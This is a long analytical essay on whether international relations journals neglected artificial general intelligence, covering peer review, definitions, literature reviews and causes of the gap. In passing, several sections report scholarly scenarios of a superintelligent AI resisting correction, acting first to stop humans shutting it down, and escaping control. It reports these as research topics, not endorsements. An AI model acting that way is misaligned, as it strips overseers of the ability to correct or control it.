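# International Relations Journals and Claims about AGI: Sound Filter or Blind Spot?

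## IR journals, peer review and the dispute over AGI

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and across borders. It includes security studies, which covers war, deterrence and military power. IR scholars have published a good deal on artificial intelligence, but mostly on narrow AI, which performs particular tasks such as recognising targets. The field's peer-reviewed journals contain much less on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or on superintelligence, which would far exceed humans in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the field has focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI.

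Some defend this gap, arguing that referees rightly kept out speculation that lacked evidence. Others argue that the journals left the discipline unprepared while AI capabilities advanced. Both camps tend to assume that journals turned AGI work away, but whether they did is an open question.

### The journals and the alternatives to them

Lynn-Jones, in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, sorted the outlets for writing on war and security into three groups. He had worked on International Security, a Harvard-based quarterly, for most of the period from 1987 to 2018. The first group is general IR journals, which cover the whole field. The best known are International Organization, International Studies Quarterly and World Politics, and the group also includes the European Journal of International Relations. The second group is smaller and concentrates on security. It includes International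 Security, Security Studies and the Journal of Strategic Studies. Both groups use peer review, in which other scholars assess a manuscript before the editors decide whether to publish it. The third group, which includes Survival, Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy, also publishes articles on security policy but does not use academic peer review.

IR scholars also exclude outlets without peer review when they measure their own discipline. *The International Relations Discipline, 1980-2006* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2007) uses a database of research from the 12 most influential peer-reviewed journals. It leaves out Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy, which ranked above some of the 12, because neither has peer review. The scholars surveyed for the paper named International Organization, International Studies Quarterly, International Security, World Politics and the American Political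 Science Review as the top five.

Think tanks such as the RAND Corporation publish reports under their own name and on their own timetable. Authors can also write on a blog or post a preprint, a manuscript put online before any journal has accepted it. In the notes to their paper, Rendall and colleagues cite many such works, alongside books and articles from philosophy and AI ethics journals. The small number of articles in IR journals therefore does not mean that nobody was writing about AGI and world politics.

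### How a manuscript gets into print

International Security's *Submission Guidelines* describe a fairly typical route to publication. One or more editors first read each manuscript and return those they find unsuitable without external review, which academics call a desk rejection. They send the rest to two or three external reviewers, and authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Manuscripts with positive reviews go to all the editors, who choose from a short list for each issue. The editors invite some authors to revise and resubmit, without promising publication. A decision usually takes up to three or four months, and editing and printing take another five or six.

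Referees advise editors, who make the final decision. Nedal and Nexon (2018), in *Gender in the International Studies Quarterly Review Process*, explained that editors at that journal sometimes declined manuscripts whose referees had recommended revision or better, based on "fairly subjective" judgements of how much the work contributed. Their data cover October 2013 to October 2017. Until May 2016, when the journal began hiding authors' names from editors at the first reading, editors desk-rejected 36 percent of manuscripts with at least one woman author and 44 percent of the rest. Of the manuscripts that went to referees, editors rejected 75 percent at the first decision, invited revisions to 22 percent, and fully or conditionally accepted about 2 percent. They later rejected roughly 23 percent of the revised manuscripts. At those rates, about 59 of every hundred manuscripts reached referees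 and about 11 were published. That agrees with the acceptance rate of 10 to 12 percent that the journal's former lead editor gave in *Reflections on Journal Editing* (2019), a post on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, for a journal then receiving more than 650 submissions a year.

Other journals report similar or lower acceptance rates. International Organization publishes about 5 percent of submissions and rejects about 40 percent before external review, according to its *Review process* page. Security Studies accepts 11 percent and takes an average of 75 days to reach a first decision after review (publisher's page, *About this journal*). The American Journal of Political Science, which covers all of politics, accepted 7 percent in 2024 and sent 51 percent to referees, according to its editorial report, AJPS (2025). International Relations, a journal outside the leading group, averaged 23 days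 to a first response but 360 days from submission to publication (*Activity Report* for 2025).

Editors also publish their selection criteria, and an AGI manuscript would fit some of them well and others badly. International Security has a category for technology and favours broad topics and challenges to conventional wisdom. It rejects short, undocumented papers of opinion and advocacy, rarely considers highly technical work, and prefers articles that will still interest readers in a decade. On its *About this journal* page, International Organization asks for generalizable theories, better social scientific knowledge or new empirical insights. A theory of how states behave when they fear a rival's breakthrough could meet that standard, but a forecast of the year of that breakthrough probably could not.

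### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow system may be far better than any human at its task. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the examples of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which Google developed to play Go, chess and shogi. Neither could do anything outside its games. Narrow AI differs from AGI in breadth, which is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected to a simple division between narrow and general and proposed five levels instead.

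The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI as early as 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts. Definitions still differ in how capable a system must be. Rendall and colleagues require performance on most cognitive tasks at the level of "the most competent humans". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only roughly median human intelligence, while *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) requires the ability to do any cognitive task that a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a definition common in expert surveys, under which the system must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

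These differences matter because a system could pass the median-human test well before it matched the best people in every profession. Two writers who agree completely about the technology may therefore name different years for the arrival of AGI. Some writers already say that it has arrived. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. That is a serious objection to a formal theory of AGI but a weaker one in IR, where scholars use the term "great power" without an exact threshold. Vagueness damages an argument about AGI most when the conclusion depends on where the threshold lies, as it does in a forecast.

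Superintelligence is easier to define than AGI, since it lies well beyond any of these thresholds. *AI as IA* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. Writers connect AGI to superintelligence through the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to do AI research would build better AI, which would do the research better still. The faster this process, the less time states would have to adapt between the two stages. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes the frequent use of the two terms interchangeably, which hides the question of how quickly one would lead to the other.

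### Four kinds of claim about AGI

An article "about AGI" may assert any of several things, and they need different evidence.

Claims about possibility are that engineers can build AGI or superintelligence, perhaps soon. Claims about timing attach a date or a probability to this. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Claims about power and war concern what states would do. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, for instance by finding and destroying an adversary's missile submarines, and a rival might attack to prevent this. Claims about loss of control are that an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, resist correction and end up governing or destroying humans.

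Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains all of these except a firm date. Bostrom argued that machines could surpass human intelligence, possibly soon after matching it. He also argued that the first project to build such a machine might be able to dominate the world, and that a system with badly specified goals could escape its makers' control. He reported surveys of expert opinion on timing but did not commit to a year.

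The claims can be true or false independently of each other. A scholar who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still ask how governments would act if they believed it was five years away. Such conditional analysis asks what would follow if a technology existed, without asserting that it will. IR scholars are well equipped for conditional analysis of war or the balance of power. They have no special skill in predicting progress in machine learning, and a political science referee would have trouble checking such a prediction. No single discipline covers loss of control. Its premises come largely from computer science and philosophy, but if those premises hold, the consequences would affect every state.

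### The two views

The case for the journals starts with limited space. A journal that prints one manuscript in ten or twenty must reject much competent work, and it can reasonably prefer articles about weapons and organisations that exist. AGI offered no cases to compare and no agreed definition. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, asked how anyone can "constructively define" something that by hypothesis we cannot now conceive of. He also argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Publishing unsound work also does harm, because a refereed article lends authority to its claims. Rendall and colleagues, who want AGI taken seriously, report Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. A journal that had printed that story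 with too little scrutiny might have helped to start the race. Researchers whose work a journal rejected could still publish it through a think tank, in a magazine or on a preprint server.

Critics of the journals answer that shifts in power, arms races and preventive war are the core of what IR studies, so a technology that might bring all of them deserved early attention even if the odds were modest. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. In 2024, without waiting for the discipline, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Scholars cannot catch up quickly, since articles take most of a year to appear and longer to have any influence. Lynn-Jones thought that articles affect policy mainly through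 students who read them and later enter government. He also recalled an earlier failure, when few IR scholars in the 1950s tested the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, and few asked how much Southeast Asia mattered strategically while the American war in Vietnam was growing.

Much of the dispute comes from treating four separate questions as one. One is whether journals rejected AGI work, which can only be answered with data on submissions and decisions. The editorial figures above count manuscripts, acceptances and days, but none counts manuscripts on AGI. AGI work can also be missing from journals because authors never submitted it.

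Hype here means a claim stated with more confidence than its evidence supported at the time, whether or not the claim later turned out to be right.

A shortage of articles is also different from a blind spot, which is a lasting, harmful gap in knowledge within the discipline's remit that its scholars fail to recognise or correct. Even with few articles on AGI, existing theory may cover part of the subject. Rendall and colleagues call the dangers of losing a race or setting off a war "new versions of old concerns in IR", and regard loss of control as less familiar. If they are right, the discipline may have been reasonably prepared for AGI as an instrument of states but poorly prepared for AGI that states could not control.

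This leaves the question of what standard of evidence would have worked better. Any filter will sometimes accept unsound work and reject sound work. Loosening it means rejecting less sound work but accepting more unsound work, unless editors find a better way to tell them apart.

The answers need not all favour the same side. Journals may have rejected few papers on AGI and still have had a blind spot, if authors took their work elsewhere and nobody in the discipline noticed. Many forecasts may have been hype while the questions behind them were sound, so an editor could have been right to reject an article that gave a year for AGI's arrival but wrong to reject one on what a nuclear-armed state would do if it believed a rival was about to build AGI.

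## What IR journals published on AI and what they left out

IR journals have published on AI. *AI Technologies and International Relations* (Bode 2024) cites a 2022 article in International Security on why drones had not revolutionised war, and a 2023 article in the European Journal of International Relations on keeping human control over the use of force. More recently, the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote an article about AI and strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. He discussed it in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), an episode of the Texas National Security Review's podcast.

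The gap in IR journals' coverage of AI concerns AGI. Several articles mention AGI, but articles that make it their subject appear to be rare.

### Two reviews of the literature

Bode's review appeared in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. She found that IR scholarship on AI has a "longer-than-expected trajectory" and centres on four themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics.

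Scholars of the balance of power ask what would happen if one state led the others in AI, and many regard competition between China and the United States as almost inevitable. Others doubt that AI brings large military advantages. Scholars of governance ask how states and international organisations could regulate AI, and why their agreements so far have been vague and mostly non-binding. Research on disinformation covers state propaganda campaigns and realistic fake videos. Scholars of ethics ask which tasks people may hand over to machines, especially in war.

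Bode also described newer research that treats technology as a product of society, questions the idea of an AI arms race, or studies technology companies and the Global South. AGI could have come up in several of these areas, but she mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Her definition of AI, borrowed from a computer scientist, is broad enough to include AGI, since it covers any attempt to make machines that do more than their programmers told them to do. She did mention Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments discussed losing control of advanced AI, but as an example of how technology companies gain influence over governance.

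Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR* (2024) introduced a forum, or set of short connected articles, in International Studies Review. It began with a survey of 480 AI researchers, 73 percent of whom agreed that automation by AI was likely to bring social change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. More than a third found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Baele and Bukhari then divided the IR literature into work on war, on international law and norms, and on strategy, with examples including autonomous weapons, campaigns to ban them, automated escalation in a nuclear crisis, and AI that helps leaders avoid errors of judgement. They did not name AGI or superintelligence. They concluded that AI seemed to deepen existing rivalries and inequalities rather than overturn the international system, although they thought its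 implications for the discipline might resemble those of nuclear technology in the 1940s and 1950s.

The two reviews give different accounts of how this literature began. Bode says IR scholars at first focused mainly on war and security in a narrow sense, especially autonomous weapons. Baele and Bukhari trace the first attempts to the early 1990s and describe them as "much broader". Both could be right if scholars started with general questions about AI and turned to weapons as armed forces adopted the technology. Most of the literature is recent. Bode dates its steady growth to the 2010s and a surge to the 2020s, and Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen noted the same surge in their contribution to the forum.

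A short review can easily leave out a small topic, so the lack of any mention of AGI is weak evidence that nobody wrote about it. For example, both reviews cite a 2016 article by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne in the Journal of Strategic Studies for its arguments about the balance of power, strategic decisions and competition between states. Neither mentions that the article also discusses general AI.

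Rendall and colleagues wrote that the field has focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, but they gave no count. They also had a reason to stress the gap, since they were trying to fill it with their own paper. Scholars often introduce their work by pointing to a gap. In 2018, for example, both Horowitz and Payne described the academic literature on AI and security as thin.

In *War and peace in the age of AI*, an essay on the wider effects of AI on international security, Sticher observed that most research stayed focused on the military even as AI developed from narrow applications into more capable general-purpose models. This supports Rendall and colleagues' view that the research was narrow, but it does not confirm their exact claim, because a general-purpose model is not necessarily an AGI.

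### What IR articles say about general AI

The article by Ayoub and Payne is an early exception. Most of its 27 pages cover the psychology of strategy and the military potential of narrow AI, but it turns to general AI near the end. Rendall and colleagues cite one of its last pages for the idea that humans and a powerful AI could face a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. Humans might want to shut the system down before it became too strong, and the system might act first to prevent this. At least one refereed IR journal had therefore published an argument about conflict between humans and general AI by 2016.

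Payne returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in *Survival*. The article compares AI with nuclear weapons and mentions AGI on five of its 24 pages of text. Payne considered AGI distant and expected narrow systems to long outperform more general ones at their own tasks. Even so, he described a possible race to build AGI, in which a small lead in the quality of AI might accelerate, perhaps as far as a "superintelligent" AGI, and rivals who feared domination might take great risks to avoid it. He argued that nuclear weapons would reduce this danger, but only if the leader's AI could not prevent rivals from retaliating after a first strike. He thought it perhaps more likely that states would be unsure whose AI was better, and would bluff and miscalculate as a result.

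This is conditional analysis, but it takes up only part of one paragraph. Payne also suggested that an AGI might develop motivations of its own. He treated this as a principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf pursues different aims, so he could discuss loss of control using a concept social scientists already used. But *Survival* does not use academic peer review, so his article is evidence of what a strategic studies scholar wanted to write about, not of what referees would have accepted.

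Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, described AGI and then set it aside. He placed AI systems on a continuum from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to a superintelligent AGI that could solve a broad class of problems. He cited Bostrom's warning about loss of control. Between the two he put "transformative AI", which can go beyond a narrow task but is not superintelligent.

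Horowitz gave two reasons for limiting his article to narrow AI. He thought narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and he noted that experts disagreed about whether AGI would arrive fairly soon or was still hundreds of years away. To illustrate the uncertainty, he cited a survey in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

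The forecast about armed forces was a good reason for an article on military power to concentrate on narrow AI. Expert disagreement is a weaker reason for leaving AGI out, because it also means that some experts expected AGI soon. Even when experts disagree, an article can analyze what would follow if AGI were developed.

Leaving AGI out also limited Horowitz's conclusions. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. He argued that if private companies drove progress and armed forces could adapt commercial algorithms, the technology would spread quickly and the first state to use it would soon lose its advantage. He allowed that AI could instead spread slowly, and the advantage last, if the most important military AI came from defence research or if only the richest states and companies could afford the computing power.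 Neither scenario includes the danger Payne raised in the same year, an intelligence explosion in which the leader might pull so far ahead that rivals could not catch up by copying.

Baele and Bukhari summarised Horowitz as arguing that the spread of AI made a first-mover effect on power politics unlikely. They left out his restriction to narrow AI and his alternative scenario. A reader of their introduction could easily mistake a finding about narrow AI in one set of conditions for one about AI in general. This is a more serious problem than a shortage of articles, because a reader who knows the literature does not cover AGI can look elsewhere.

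Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, came closer to AGI, though her abstract does not use the term. Writing for the fiftieth-anniversary issue of the Review of International Studies, which looked ahead to the next fifty years of global politics, she asked how individuals and formal organisations qualify as moral agents, meaning bearers of duties, and what a machine would need to qualify as well. She found that machines currently lack the necessary "reflexive autonomy", and warned that confusing the different kinds of agent weakens the idea of responsibility in war. Her question applies to future machines as much as to present ones, but it is different from whether AGI is possible. Definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a system could match the best humans at most cognitive tasks and still not qualify as a moral agent by her standard.

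Some authors said they left out AGI to avoid exaggeration. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, discussed a book by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala that examines AI through the main theories of IR. The book distinguished narrow from general AI, noted that existing systems were narrow, and concluded that they gave no reason to fear that superintelligent AI would soon replace states and other traditional actors. Arsenault approved of the distinction because it guarded against hyperbole that could mislead policymakers. But she criticised the book for not asking whether non-human agents could eventually undermine the realist assumption that states are the main actors in world politics. Her two judgements are compatible, because the evidence available in 2023 could justify doubt about a near-term takeover without making it pointless to ask what would happen to realism if machines became independent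 actors.

Other articles mention AGI only as an item in a list. *Global, selective, or both* (2026), an article on international cooperation over AI governance, argues that countries might neglect safety rules to help their own companies. It lists several possible results, including breaches of privacy, the early release of biased systems and "an unrestrained push for artificial general intelligence". It cites two sources on the last point, then turns to AI-powered warfare. A search for the term would find this article, but a reader would learn little about AGI from it.

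These examples support Rendall and colleagues. They show that IR scholars knew about AGI by 2016 at the latest, and that some thought it could change the balance of power or lead to conflict with humans. Those who mentioned AGI in articles about AI and war gave it a few sentences or a few pages, then returned to systems that armed forces already had or expected soon.

### Where IR arguments about superintelligence appeared

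Longer arguments appeared elsewhere, and many of them used IR theory. In 2019, for example, Maurizio Tinnirello published a chapter on offensive realism, AI and global hegemony in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Offensive realism is the theory that states seek as much power as they can get because no world government exists to protect them, and that the safest state is one that dominates all the others. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter when they argue that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, with a hierarchy under its own control.

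AI & Society, a journal about the social effects of technology, has published several articles on similar themes. In 2016 it published a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Rendall and colleagues cite this model for the risk that competition encourages developers to loosen restraints. Later articles in the journal covered the international governance of advancing AI, the possibility of war between AI and humanity, and a universal peace treaty as protection against a militarised superintelligence.

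In a 2024 article in Isonomia Quarterly, an online journal, Daniel Deudney, an IR theorist known for his work on republican government and security, and Devanshu Singh connect the problem of controlling superintelligence with constitutional limits on power. They wrote that such a system would have powers that humans have traditionally attributed to "gods and God". Drawing on this comparison, Rendall and colleagues suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. If so, IR theory may have more to contribute on the period before superintelligence than on what follows it.

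Think tanks studied the run-up to AGI in detail. RAND published a working paper in 2025 on the risk that a state would attack a rival to stop it from developing advanced AI, and another study that treated the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by competing although both would do better by cooperating. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) brought together experts on AI, IR and national security. They discussed whether the greater danger was the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself, and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. They considered traditional arms control unsuitable for AGI and proposed alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

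Horowitz set AGI aside in a 2018 journal article. In 2025, Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre he directs, published a collection about it. He also helped edit the 2025 RAND volume in which Fearon criticised fears of superintelligence. In Texas National Security Review in 2021, Paul Scharre questioned the idea of an AI arms race. He also turned to AGI later, contributing a chapter called "The AGI moment" to a 2026 university press book on the geopolitics of AI. By the mid-2020s, established security scholars were willing to write about AGI, often in collections and reports.

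Publication outside the leading IR journals is a poor guide to a paper's quality. AI & Society and Global Policy are both peer-reviewed, and Global Policy published Bostrom's 2017 discussion of the strategic effects of openness in AI development. Other outlets have published much bolder forecasts. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Zweibelson expected AI that exceeds human cognition within a decade or less and "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought.

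### What a count would require

Neither review counted articles on AGI, and Rendall and colleagues gave no figure for the narrow-AI articles they meant. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, particularly for 2025 and 2026, because both reviews date from 2024. Relevant work can also be published under another topic. In 2026, for example, Rendall published an article in the European Journal of International Relations on lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues use it to argue that success in aligning AGI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war led them to act as if deterrence would never fail.

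A count would first need a fixed list of journals. The 12 in the database that Maliniak and colleagues used would be a reasonable core, with the main security journals added. *Survival* would need a separate category, and *AI & Society* would be left out because the question is what IR journals published.

The search would have to cover full texts, because a search of titles would miss Payne's and Horowitz's articles. It would also need several terms, since authors write "human-level AI", "strong AI", "transformative AI" and "advanced AI" as well as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Searching for "AGI" alone would produce false results in security journals, because navies have long used the abbreviation for intelligence-gathering ships.

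Researchers would then have to read what they found and classify it, for example as follows.

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Discusses AI without AGI or an equivalent term | Baele and Bukhari |
| Set aside | Describes AGI, then excludes it from the analysis | Horowitz |
| In passing | Uses AGI in a list or a short scenario | *Global, selective, or both*; Payne |
| Main subject | Makes a central claim that depends on AGI | Rendall and colleagues |

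Two people should classify each article independently, since some cases are debatable. Payne's scenario, for example, is short but contains more argument about AGI than a bare mention. Sceptical articles should count too, since an article that argued at length against the possibility of superintelligence would still cover the subject.

If the journals had published 200 articles on AI in a decade and six were mainly about AGI, the other 194 would make up 97 percent. "Overwhelmingly" would then be accurate, but six articles could still be enough to start a debate. It would also help to know how the same journals treated other technologies before anyone had built them, such as space-based missile defence in the 1980s. If those received equally little attention, the small number of AGI articles would reflect a general habit of waiting for a technology to exist. If they received much more, there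 would have to be a reason specific to AGI.

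## Gatekeeping: rejection, self-selection or too few submissions

No journal appears to have published figures on AGI submissions, so the idea that AGI articles are scarce because editors and referees rejected them remains a hypothesis.

At least three mechanisms could produce the shortage of AGI papers. Editors and referees might reject them more often than comparable papers on other subjects. Authors might self-select, avoiding AGI, presenting it as something more familiar or sending their work elsewhere because they expect rejection or no career credit. Or most IR scholars may not work on AGI at all, because they think it is remote, find it uninteresting or lack the training.

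| Mechanism | Trace in a journal's submission files | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Many AGI manuscripts, accepted less often than similar work on other subjects | The same papers appear later in other journals or stay online as preprints |
| Self-selection | Few AGI manuscripts, some of them under another name | IR scholars write about AGI in reports, edited books and other fields' journals |
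| Few researchers | Few AGI manuscripts | IR scholars write little about AGI anywhere, and most of the work comes from other fields |

IR scholars' publications fit self-selection fairly well, since Horowitz, Payne and Scharre have all written about AGI outside the refereed journals. But a book chapter can begin as an article that a journal rejected, and readers can't tell this from the finished text. Editors of books and reports also invite contributions, so a scholar may write a chapter on AGI without considering a journal.

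The mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A scholar who hears that a colleague's AGI paper failed at three journals may never write one, so a few early rejections could keep submissions low long after editors had become more open. An editor might then truthfully say that hardly any AGI papers arrive. Authors can also expect hostility that does not exist. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview, includes a story from computer science about a doctoral student and a supervisor who met at an AI safety conference, neither having known that the other was interested in the subject.

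### Why published articles cannot settle the question

Readers can't tell from the number of AGI papers a journal publishes whether it favours the topic, because they don't see how many were submitted. A hypothetical journal accepts 8 percent of submissions and has published two papers on AGI. If authors submitted four AGI papers, the journal accepted half of them, about six times its usual rate, and seems to have favoured the topic. If they submitted 25, it treated AGI like other topics. If they submitted 100, it accepted 2 percent, a quarter of its usual rate, and seems to have disfavoured the topic.

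Chance makes this harder still. A journal that received 40 AGI papers and had no preference for or against them would accept about three on average, but it would accept two or fewer more than a third of the time. With 100 submissions, it would accept two or fewer only about once in 90 times. Few journals are likely to have received 100 papers on AGI, so researchers would probably have to pool the files of several journals over several years.

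Even a clearly lower acceptance rate for AGI papers would not prove prejudice. These papers might come disproportionately from philosophers and computer scientists who do not know the IR literature, and referees could fairly mark them down for that. An ordinary acceptance rate could also hide some bias, if only confident, well-established authors submitted AGI papers and those papers were better than average.

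Political scientists have already investigated a similar gap. In 2017 Teele and Thelen documented that women published less in the discipline's leading journals than their share of the profession would suggest. Editors at five journals, including International Studies Quarterly and World Politics, then examined their own files, and none found systematic gender bias in editorial decisions. Brown and Samuels presented these studies in *Introduction to Gender in the Journals, Continued*. *Explaining Gender in the Journals* summarises the results: women submitted fewer manuscripts than expected, but editors accepted work by women and men at similar rates.

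The gender gap therefore seems to arise mostly before submission, which the published articles alone could not have shown. The AGI gap may have a different cause. The audits also left open why women submitted less, and one possible reason is that they expected unfair treatment. Equal acceptance rates would clear editors of treating submissions unequally, but editors could still have discouraged authors from submitting.

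### What scholars have reported

Without submission data, the most direct evidence is what scholars say about their own experience. The fullest account comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied the causes of war at Yale and by 2018 directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that almost all the political scientists he had spoken with thought research on advanced AI was important, interesting and worth pursuing. The difficulty was method, because some branches of the discipline prefer statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to events that have not happened. Dafoe thought economists were moving faster, because some were already modelling what advanced AI could do to growth and employment.

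He believed scholars could do much of this research inside universities if they learned to present it as a familiar problem. A student could write about dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses), industrial policy, or past attempts at international control, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear energy. Few professors worked on advanced AI, but he had found a good number at Oxford and Yale who would supervise a student's research if the student framed it well.

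This kind of reframing would make AGI research look rarer than it is, since a search for the term would miss an article on dual-use technology written with AGI in mind. It could also change what the articles say, because the vocabulary of IR suits the control of dangerous materials and competition between states, but not a machine that resists its makers. Authors who followed Dafoe's advice would probably have written more about AGI as a tool of states than about loss of control.

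Dafoe himself delayed working on AI. He had long been interested in it, and for years he said he would start after tenure. He changed his mind in 2016, when AlphaGo showed that machines could master Go, and contacted Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Tenure was only one reason for the delay. He had first entered a doctoral programme in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to study AI and humanity, but found that it concentrated on how societies construct technology. He then moved to political science, where war between great powers drew him away from AI.

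Dafoe's testimony suggests self-selection, but he was describing conversations, and a scholar who calls a colleague's project interesting may still recommend rejecting a paper on it. He was also recruiting researchers at the time and had reason to be encouraging. He did not mention any AGI manuscript that a journal had rejected.

A specialist in autonomous weapons who left academia in about 2017 for a leading AI company was more critical. She complained that political scientists praise interdisciplinary work but are reluctant to hire or give tenure to the people who do it, and that universities gave scholars little credit for advising governments and international organisations. Her complaint concerns careers rather than journals, and her research was on weapons and military AI rather than AGI. But if she was right, young scholars would have had good reason to avoid AGI even if every editor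 had been willing to consider it, because the subject requires some knowledge of computer science and much of its audience is outside political science.

Neither of them reported a rejection. The clearest report of one comes from economics. In November 2025 an economics professor said that seven journals had desk-rejected a paper he wrote with a colleague on economic growth and the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, although audiences at conferences and seminars had received it well. One of the seven was a journal of futures studies, whose editors replied that the topic was outside its scope.

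An eighth journal sent the paper to referees, who recommended rejection. One objected that the probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and lacked empirical support. The professor answered that the argument did not depend on any particular probability, because under most of the paper's assumptions even a very small risk of extinction justified spending more to reduce it. The referee had a fair point, since nobody can measure these probabilities. But if the professor described the paper correctly, the objection did not affect its main conclusion, which was conditional. Referees could easily make the same mistake with an IR paper that asks what states would do if AGI were near.

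Whether seven desk rejections in a row suggest bias depends on how often the journals desk-reject papers. At International Organization's rate of about 40 percent, a typical paper would be desk-rejected seven times in a row about once in 600 attempts, if each decision were independent. At journals that desk-reject 72 percent, it would happen about once in ten. The decisions are not independent, however, because the same weakness in a manuscript can lead several journals to reject it. The report of seven rejections is also one author's account of his own paper. Another researcher replied that he had published about ten refereed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections.

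Accepted papers can also be informative when a journal publishes its referees' reports. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, a 2019 article on how governments could reduce the risk from AGI, is one example. A first-round referee found it well structured and easy to read, asked for proofreading, and wrote that the only real problem was a badly written abstract. The referee did not object to AGI as a subject. But the article appeared in a computing journal's special issue on superintelligence, and the editors had presumably chosen referees who took the subject seriously. The leading IR journals do not publish their referees' reports, so outsiders cannot check whether referees there object to AGI as a subject.

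The available testimony about IR points to career incentives and method more than to rejection, partly because rejection is harder to see from outside. Journals keep their decisions confidential and authors seldom publicize rejections, whereas scholars can explain in an interview why they waited for tenure.

### The environment as a comparison

IR journals have neglected other important subjects, including environmental politics. *Reversing the Marginalization of Global Environmental Politics in International Relations* (Green and Hale 2017) used the database of 12 leading journals that Maliniak and colleagues had described, by then extended to 2012. Of 5,306 articles published since 1980, only 65 (1.23 percent) belonged mainly to environmental politics, and two dealt with fisheries. Counting every article with a substantive focus on the environment raised the total to 124 (2.34 percent).

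In a February 2016 survey of American IR scholars, 51 percent placed climate change among the three most important policy issues facing the United States, almost as many as chose conflict in the Middle East. Yet in a 2014 survey, only 3.2 percent named the environment as their main area of research, and another 3.8 percent named it as a secondary interest.

These figures suggest that most scholars who cared about climate change worked on something else, and that those who did study it were under-represented in the leading journals. If each scholar in the 2016 survey named three issues, climate change received about 17 percent of all the choices, roughly five times the 3.2 percent of scholars who mainly studied the environment. If the share of articles on the subject had also been 3.2 percent, the journals would have published about 170 of them rather than 65.

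The second of these losses is less certain than the first. Green and Hale called the comparison inexact, and it compares a 2014 survey with articles going back to 1980, when fewer scholars may have studied the environment. They also wrote that they had not observed the articles that failed to appear in top journals, so their data, like a count of AGI articles, cannot separate rejection from self-selection.

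They could, however, test some explanations. Environmental specialists did not seem more inclined to activism than other IR scholars, and their articles were no more likely to contain policy prescriptions. But women made up 34 percent of environmental specialists and 26 percent of other IR scholars, and women published less in the top journals generally. Graduate students also read very little on the environment. In a study of reading lists at 42 universities, less than 1 percent of the readings concerned environmental politics, and none came from the subfield's main journal.

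Green and Hale suggested that the neglect could sustain itself. Authors with a good environmental paper had reason to send it to a specialist journal, where they could expect interested readers. The general journals then published little on the subject, and new scholars saw few examples of successful work. AI & Society and the AI ethics journals may similarly draw AGI papers away from general IR journals. An author who sends a paper there gets informed referees and reaches interested readers faster, but few IR scholars will come across it.

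Green and Hale also attributed part of the gap to delay, since research programmes change slowly and good research takes years. About 24 percent of the environmental articles in the database came from 2010 to 2012, and 60 percent of those were about climate change. The leading journals did respond to the subject, but decades after governments had begun negotiating environmental treaties.

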